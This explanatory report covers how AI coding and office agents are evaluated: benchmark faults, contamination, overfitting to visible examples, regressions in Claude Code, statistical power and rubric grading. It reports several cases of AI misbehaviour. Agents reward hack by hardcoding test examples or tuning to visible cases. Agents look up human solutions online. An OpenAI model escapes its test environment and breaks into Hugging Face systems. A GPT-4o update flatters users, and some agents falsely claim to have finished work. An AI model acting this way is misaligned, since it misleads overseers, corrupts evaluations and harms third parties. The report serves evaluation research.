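Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit when they all work from the same incomplete list of requirements, because they can all miss the same omission. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that developers withhold the final checks from the agent that writes the code, but says that this leaves the requirement and model gaps open. For those, it relies on a person approving the requirements and on evidence from the running program.

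### Agents that build for the examples they can see

Krentsel and colleagues call the database trick *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting something the requirements or test conditions left out. An agent can arrive at such a trick without intending to deceive, by trying hundreds of changes and keeping the fastest one.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured a milder version of the problem by asking coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or one that repairs bugs. For each of the ten tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases. It could submit its work repeatedly to see its score on the examples. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six new cases, which also tested parts of the requirement that the examples had left out.

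Eleven of the 50 runs finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of them had written the two examples into its code.

Much of the drop can be explained without cheating, because two examples can't cover a long requirement and many of the agents crashed or ran out of time on new input. Across all the runs the researchers traced, 58% of attempts at new cases failed a basic validity check, nearly always because of a crash or a timeout. Choosing runs because they scored at least 90 on two cases also favours lucky ones. When the researchers rebuilt all ten tasks with more time per case, the average score was 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on new cases, a smaller but still large gap.

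Five other tasks give cleaner evidence because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agents had to improve an existing agent's score on a benchmark. On average, they raised the score by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and gave each kind its own ready-made instructions. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

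Showing an agent more examples doesn't reliably solve this. In a smaller experiment on two tasks, giving the agent two examples instead of none raised the hidden score by about 30 points. Giving it four instead of two made no difference on PDF translation, and on a task that produced slides the score fell from 33.5 to 15.2. With three runs per condition, that fall could be partly chance. Asking the coding agent to write extra cases and test its own work didn't clearly raise the average either.

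Visible scores can still help developers choose between attempts. *OWE-Bench* (2026) had fourteen models attempt 21 engineering tasks eight times each. Picking the attempt with the best visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points compared with picking one at random, about half the gain from a perfect choice. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on visible and hidden scores. A developer can therefore use visible scores to choose among several versions and still badly misjudge how well the chosen one will work for users.

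Some agents break the rules of the test more openly. METR discarded several runs from its first study because the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub, which hosts both projects. Krentsel and colleagues describe a more serious case from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model went looking for the benchmark's answers during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited an unknown flaw in its closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

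### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped to create, partly because many of the tests fail good code. Its engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
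|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests for a tool called pylint load a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| The tests check things that the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the task describes only one of them |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that knew only the issue and the code would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

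OpenAI's finding on faulty tests can be reconciled with METR's second study, in which maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had also judged the benchmark's error rate relatively low. METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and maintainers also refused most of the AI patches that had passed the tests. A patch could solve the problem, fail an unfair test and still be too untidy to merge. OpenAI also looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be most common.

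OpenAI's other reason was *contamination*, which means that a model was trained on the tasks or their answers. The projects in SWE-bench and their bug fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the Django username task, reproduced the description and the change from `$` to `\Z`.

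Contamination can also hide the effect of unfair tests. One Django task requires an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Each of those patches may work, so reviewing the code alone gives no reason to fail them. The passes are still misleading, because a user with a new bug can't count on the agent having already seen the fix.

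By then the benchmark had also become poor at distinguishing between the best agents. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the leading entries all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51. Changing the harness around a single model moved its score by up to 29.8 points, more than the spread among the top thirty entries.

### What has replaced it

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. In one task, the instructions specify a single space at the start of each line, but the hidden tests require two. A separate audit by one person, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24%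 of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

OpenAI's audit also looked for tests that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to its mostly automated review, and in 9.4% according to human engineers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes.

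No single benchmark has become the standard since then. FrontierCode, made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, comes closest to addressing METR's question. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grader combines tests with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the score in that version is an average over five attempts, and an attempt gets zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge or if the agent looked up the solution online. The main set has 100 tasks, which represent at least 4,000 hours of expert work.

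Agents score much lower on FrontierCode than they did on the older benchmarks. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These figures are averages of partial scores, so maintainers wouldn't necessarily merge 45.5% of Opus's patches. The tasks are also deliberately harder and larger than before, so it's impossible to say how much of the drop comes from stricter grading.

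Another approach is to keep the code secret, which reduces contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from private company systems, such as billing and tax, that agents can't have seen in training. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solves 38.8%. However, outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair, and ten tasks are too few to support broad conclusions about software work.

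Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. SWE-bench already publishes the result of every submission on every task, which allowed *Coding Agents Have Converged* to show how similar the leading agents had become.

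### After the merge

Maintainers miss bugs, so their approval is not a perfect standard either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects to see how many soon needed a fix. The study looked for later pull requests that repaired something, changed one of the same files and were merged within 30 days. An LLM judge then decided whether each one corrected the earlier change. A human reviewer agreed with 90% of a sample of the judge's positive verdicts.

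To compare agents with people fairly, the researchers used only merges from the same period.

| Author of the merged change | Merges | Followed by a confirmed fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 | 3.68% |
| People | 4,063 | 95 | 2.34% |

Within the same projects, the odds that a merge needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The true odds for agents could therefore be only slightly higher than for people or more than twice as high. The overall shares differed by about 13 fixes per thousand merges, and most merges in both groups had no confirmed fix within the month.

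The agents and the people may have been working on different kinds of changes, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents write worse code for the same job. Both shares are probably too low, because the method misses faults fixed after more than 30 days or in a different file. The agents' changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may do better or worse.

The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, while people opened 27.4%. Changes that later needed a fix looked much like the others when they were merged. Within a single project, though, a pull request with ten times as many commits (saved rounds of changes) as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, even when both changed the same number of files.

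## Claude Code in spring 2026: clean test results and complaining users

Coding benchmarks usually start each task from scratch, with a fixed copy of a project and a fixed harness. People use Claude Code on their own projects, sometimes in sessions they keep open for days, while Anthropic keeps updating the harness. In early March 2026, some users began complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes that the company had tested before release.

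| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn after a long pause | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep text short | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes also affected Anthropic's toolkit for building agents and its Cowork product. They did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models directly, so a developer who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

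### A lower default for reasoning

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model thinks. More thinking generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly worse than high but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March.

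Anthropic's internal tests did show a loss from this change, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right to conclude that the tests caught none of the three problems. An average score can easily hide how much a loss matters. Suppose a test set has 90 easy tasks, which the agent solves at both effort settings, and 10 hard ones, of which it solves six at high effort and three at medium. The score falls from 96 to 93 at medium effort, but someone who brings only hard tasks now succeeds half as often.

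Anthropic added a notice at startup and a clearer way to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. In their feedback, users said they would rather have the better results by default and choose less thinking for simple jobs, so staying on medium was weak evidence of satisfaction. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

### Reasoning deleted on every turn

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reasons for an edit remain available to the model later. Anthropic also caches each recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the conversation is dropped from the cache, and the next message incurs the cost of the whole history again. According to a Claude Code team member cited by InfoQ, this message can use up a significant share of a subscriber's allowance if the session is very long.

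On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost with a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

A developer might come back from lunch and ask the agent to change a payment system. The agent works out that it must leave one function alone because the mobile app depends on it. Two messages later, that reasoning has been deleted. The agent can see that it left the function alone but not why, so it may now rewrite the function. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why other users complained that their allowances were running out too fast.

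The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only when a session sat idle for over an hour and then continued for several turns. A test that runs a new session without pausing never reaches that state, however long it runs. Node-level tests of the refund workflow similarly missed outdated information. A test with a simulated clock could presumably reach the state in seconds, if someone thought to write one.

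Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Idle sessions are normal for some users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on one computer after closing dozens more, and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones. Willison is a heavy user and probably not typical, but a test suite without idle sessions would cover less than half of Willison's prompting time.

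Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which change to examine and doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

### A limit on words

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so before its release Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's *system prompt*, the standing instructions the harness gives the model. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

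While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter text led to worse code. Perhaps the model uses the text between tool calls to record what it has found and what it plans to do next. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might not have been enough.

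Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and a broad set will produce some drops by chance. With 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing one line also takes little effort, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to do it. As further support, InfoQ cites a Reddit user who reported that a script countering the brevity instructions improved the agent's work, but one person's impression, without comparison runs, adds little evidence.

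### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but had trouble telling them apart from the usual feedback. Suppose, for example, that 2% of sessions lead to a complaint in an average week, and that this figure varies between 1.8% and 2.2% as new users arrive and people try harder tasks. A fault that doubles the complaint rate in 5% of sessions would raise the overall rate to only 2.1%, which is within the normal range.

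Users also reported different problems. In late March, someone who opened a new session for every job would have noticed only the lower effort, while someone who had set the effort back to high but returned to old sessions would have noticed only the forgetfulness. A user who set the effort to high and always opened new sessions would have noticed neither. From 10 to 16 April none of the three changes was active in an up-to-date copy, so anyone who tried to reproduce an earlier complaint that week would probably have failed. The brevity instruction then arrived along with a new model, and users could easily have blamed the model for the instruction's effects.

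### How many runs it takes to see a three-point drop

A small drop is easy to miss even when the tests cover the right situations. Suppose the old version of an agent succeeds 80% of the time and the new one 77%. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a statistical test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, each version needs about n runs, where

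n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

| Runs of each version | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 7% |
| 500 | 2.6 points | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 37% |
| 2,940 | 1.1 points | 80% |

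With 100 runs of each version, the worse one scores at least as high as the better one about a third of the time. A ten-point drop is much easier to detect and takes only about 290 runs of each.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the two versions get different results on only 10% of tasks, about 870 tasks are enough. But this works only when most tasks reliably pass or reliably fail. If every task has roughly an 80% chance of passing on each run, the versions will differ on about a third of tasks through luck, and using the same tasks saves nothing.

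Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt and to keep measuring the effect of each line. Testing each line of a 50-line prompt for a three-point effect, with 2,940 runs per version, would take about 150,000 runs. Developers will probably test that precisely only for changes they already suspect. No number of runs would have exposed the caching bug in a suite without resumed sessions, because the bug didn't lower scores in that suite.

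### Two earlier cases

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when the faults were in its servers. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs had appeared a few days earlier, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also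 limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, but even those would have missed the 2026 caching bug unless some left a session idle for an hour.

In OpenAI's case, feedback from live users was misleading. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had been an extra reward signal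 in training and were also among the measures in the user trial, so the trial was likely to favour whatever the training had exaggerated. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use changes over time.

### Measuring agents in live use

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a few users first and then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a fault, but each stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear. The 2025 routing error stayed small for 24 days until a separate change multiplied it. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first. It now promises more gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

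An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the old or new version over the same period. A busy week or an angry discussion online affects both groups, so a difference between them comes from either the change or chance. The test can still miss a fault that affects few sessions. Suppose 5% of sessions are resumed after a long pause, and a bug lowers success in those from 80% to 60%. Overall success drops by one point, and detecting that takes about 25,600 sessions per version. If analysts look at resumed sessions separately, they need only about 80 per version, which they would find among 1,600 sessions of all kinds. But they have to think of checking that group, and checking dozens of groups produces false alarms.

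A live A/B test also rarely records whether the agent succeeded. It uses substitutes such as ratings, preferences and time spent, which can be misleading. A long session may mean that the agent is useful or that the user keeps correcting it.

Reading a random sample of trajectories shows more directly what happened and covers users who never complain, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a sample of 100 has only a 55% chance of containing one, and a reader who saw a single bad reply would have little reason to suspect a pattern. Software can process far more trajectories. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Such an audit doesn't require anyone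 to label successes and failures. However, a change in the kind of work people request could alter the same measures, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

The kind of work people request changes quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, used an automated, privacy-protecting pipeline to study Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that the share of individual users who had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. If users give an agent harder work as it improves, its success rate may stay flat and complaints may not fall.

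Users report failures in situations that no tester thought of. Anthropic says it could find the 2026 faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. But you can't calculate a failure rate from complaints, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem and didn't report it, and a public argument can prompt more complaints even when the product hasn't changed. Users are also better at describing symptoms than causes. For example, those who complained about their usage allowances had no obvious reason to connect them with the agent's forgetfulness.

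Abandoned sessions are another possible sign of failure. People leave when an agent has disappointed them, but also when it has finished the job or they want to go home. A program that checked after an hour would count Willison's 11 idle sessions as abandoned, although Willison often comes back to such sessions a day or more later.

Failures that users don't notice are the hardest to count. Someone who believes an agent's false claim to have finished a job has no reason to complain until the missing work causes trouble. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that people can correct a worse agent while working with it, but that in automated pipelines the drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". By then, the person who finds the error may not connect it with the agent.

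### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried to measure agents' success directly on the work its own researchers give them. Its latest estimates come from *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures, which count only tasks completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
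|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had described the basic method in September under the same main title. An AI agent graded tasks using records of researchers' sessions, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The results covered only tasks whose outcome the grader could determine. The grader also counted how often people intervened. Over the previous six months, they had done so at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a plain success rate would have greatly overstated what the agents did alone. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

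Leaving out uncertain cases could change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks, the outcome is clear for 70, and agents complete 32 of those 70 unaided. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on the other 30. Tasks with a clear outcome, such as a program that runs or crashes, may well be easier for agents than tasks that end in a disputed interpretation.

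The grader's errors would probably change the measured success rates more than the trend. If the grader passed every real success and also 10% of the failures, the correction from the start of this report would lower October's 46% to 40% and March's 23% to 14%. The increase would still be large, provided the grader's error rates stayed the same.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they learned to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% with no change in the agents. A manager would benefit because more of the delegated work would get done, but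 the increase wouldn't be evidence that the agents had improved.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) compares OpenAI's 46% with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and counts Claude as leading when it does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI's figure covers only delegated tasks, and sessions in which a researcher had to step in don't count towards it. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company has the better agent.

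## Office and professional work with many acceptable answers

OpenAI's success rates for its research agents left out tasks whose outcome the grader could not determine. Much office work would fall into that group. Two accountants can write quite different reports from the same accounts, and both may be good. A program can check the totals in each report, but there is no single correct report to compare it with. Testers therefore either write a rubric or have people compare the agent's work with a professional's.

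### A rubric for one invented report

Suppose the owner of three cafés asks an agent: "Which café should we close? One page, please, and name the files you used." The folder contains last year's accounts, the leases and several hundred emails. The Market café made a profit of $70,000, Station $30,000 and Harbour $24,000. According to one email, Harbour was closed for four months for repairs, so it made $3,000 per open month, compared with $2,500 for Station. Harbour's lease runs until 2030, and Station's ends next spring.

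A tester breaks the request into weighted criteria that a grader can mark yes or no. Here are five, with the results for two reports.

| Criterion | Weight | Weak report | Good report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one café to close | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives each café's profit correctly | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the date when the chosen café's lease ends | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the files behind the figures | 10 | Yes | No |
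| Fits on one page | 10 | Yes | No |
| Score | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The weak report recommends closing Harbour because it made the least money. It leaves out the repairs, and it gives the 2030 lease date without mentioning that the owner would have to keep paying rent. The good report compares profits per open month and recommends closing Station when its lease ends. But it is a page and a half long, and it refers to "the accounts" without naming the file.

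Under *all-or-nothing* scoring, where a report passes only if it meets every criterion, the weak report passes and the good one fails. With partial credit and a pass mark of 80, both pass, but the good report would score 60 and fail if all five criteria had equal weight. No weighting can score the good report above the weak one, because the weak one earns every available point.

The tester could add a sixth criterion, "takes Harbour's closure into account", with a weight of 40. The good report would then score 120 out of 140, or 86%, and the weak one 71%. With a pass mark of 80%, only the good report would pass, but under all-or-nothing scoring both would fail. The tester would have to find the email about the repairs before writing that criterion. Requiring the report to recommend Station would be simpler, but a report that made a good case for another plan would then fail.

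Rubrics can also favour long answers. Criteria usually give credit for including something, so an agent that lists every fact in the folder will probably earn most of the credit unless another criterion penalises padding. The one-page limit discourages this, but here the better report also loses ten points because of it.

### The right restaurant and a failing grade

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to grade agents on everyday office and personal tasks. The researchers started from about 10.5 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share for research. They grouped similar requests, and a language model turned 233 of the largest groups into short scenarios, from which developers built 100 tasks. A typical task has a request of about 43 words and a folder of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages. Some files are out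 of date, and some are phishing emails. Four people other than its author reviewed each task.

A program grades ten of the tasks. For the other 90, an LLM judge opens the files that the agent created or changed and checks one criterion at a time, without seeing the reference answer. Of the 721 criteria in the rubrics, 381 concern safety, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of an email. A run has to meet every criterion to pass.

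The team ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 runs. These are the results for seven of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort levels.

| Model | Passed, single attempt | Passed all three attempts | Failed a safety criterion | Estimated cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
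| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 14.4% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% | $0.01 |

In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that a private party has booked it for that evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent's note didn't name the files that settled the budget and timing.

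The user had asked for those file names, so the criterion isn't arbitrary. But the incomplete note, which the friends could have used to go to dinner, got the same grade as a note that sent them to the restaurant with the private party. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, defends the strict rule by arguing that one missing requirement can decide whether work is ready to use, which is more convincing for a payment than for a dinner plan.

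The strict rule affects the scores much more than the ranking. Koc and colleagues rescored the same runs without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information. GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and GPT-6 Luna from 18.8% to 38.4%, but no model moved more than one place. Some of those extra passes are undeserved, since relying on an outdated record is a real mistake.

Many failures seem to happen late in the job. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of the failures involved leaving information out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. If so, in about 44% of all failures the agent found the information it needed but didn't pass it on.

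### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, human annotators graded a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%). They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 fails (80%).

All-or-nothing scoring can magnify a small error rate. About 6% of the judge's passes in the sample were wrong. If such errors were independent, a run that passed eight criteria would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.94⁸) of containing at least one wrong pass. If they all fell on the same runs, the chance would be only 6%. The true figure is probably between the two, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody graded whole submissions by hand. They also had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

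GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the models being ranked. It scored within about a point of the leader, so even a slight bias toward its own work could change the order of the top three.

### Average success and reliability

GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times, so its result varied between attempts on about a quarter of the tasks. Some of that inconsistency may come from the judge, which graded each run only once. If every task had been equally hard for Astra, its 62.5% success rate would have led it to pass all three attempts on only 24% of tasks, so it must be reliable on many tasks and weak on others.

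Muse Wonder Full did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 on single attempts, but Opus passed all three attempts on 29.4% of tasks, compared with 26.0% for Muse. Someone who gives an assistant the same kind of job every week might reasonably prefer Opus, although the gap is small.

### A small average effect of the harness

The average pass rate across models was nearly the same in every harness, from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation in scores to the model, 0.4% to the harness, and the rest to particular combinations of the two and chance. Those shares depend heavily on which models they included, because the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna makes almost any other difference look small. Among the five best models, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation.

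The choice of harness can matter a lot for a particular model, in ways the averages don't show. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% of runs in Claude Code and between 62.6% and 64.7% in the other four harnesses. Claude Fable 5.2, from the same company as Claude Code, passed 63.0% there. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable by 4.3 points in the Pi harness but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

Costs varied even more. A run with GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where the pass rate was slightly lower. The study's lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several other authors maintain OpenClaw, which performed as well as Pi on average. All five harnesses are general-purpose, so the study is weak evidence about harnesses built for one kind of work.

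### What counted as a safety failure

In 15.7% of all runs, the agent failed at least one safety criterion. Some of these failures would cost people money, as in a task about freight charges where 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Others are closer to omissions. Of the safety criteria in the 20 tasks chosen for public release, agents most often failed one that requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup. An answer that never mentions the pickup fails it.

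A run that leaves no files fails every criterion of its task, including the safety ones. Excluding such runs lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's safety failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%. Annotators also confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. That sample is too small for a precise correction, but it is reason enough to treat the 15.7% with caution. That figure measures broken safety criteria, and the rate of harmful actions is probably lower.

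The safety criteria did catch problems that the other criteria missed. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% violated a safety criterion. These runs resemble the corrupt successes in customer service.

### Programs for the facts and a judge for the writing

*Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the grading to the LLM judge. Its 105 tasks take place in simulated business services, such as email and accounting, or in broken computer workspaces that the agent has to repair. Programs first check everything they can verify from the logs and final files.

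| Part of the grade | Evidence | Typical share |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent consult the right sources? | Tool logs | 15–20% |
| Are the names, numbers and conclusions right? | The known correct data | 40–60% |
| Did the required changes happen? | Service logs or final files | 10–20% |
| Is the work complete, clear and well organised? | An LLM judge with a rubric | The rest |

In the café example, a program could check the three profits and the lease date. It could also check whether the agent opened the email about the repairs, but not whether the agent understood it. The judge would grade only the quality of the argument. In the 18 repair tasks, programs do all the grading.

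This approach guards against reports that only sound good. In tasks about onboarding new employees, agents often wrote polished but generic plans. The plans failed when they left out details about the particular employee or when the agent had skipped a required lookup. The 13 models passed only 6.8% of the human-resources tasks on average. A judge that read only the final text might well have passed more attempts, since confident wording also misled judges in customer service.

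A task passes if it scores at least 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 led the spring 2026 results with a 66.7% pass rate and an average score of 83.6. Counting partial credit can change how the models rank. Doubao Seed 2.0 passed fewer tasks than DeepSeek V3.2 (43.8% against 51.4%) but had a slightly higher average score (70.4 against 69.3). An accountant may find it useful to have a reconciliation four-fifths finished, but an automated system that pays bills based on it needs it to be complete.

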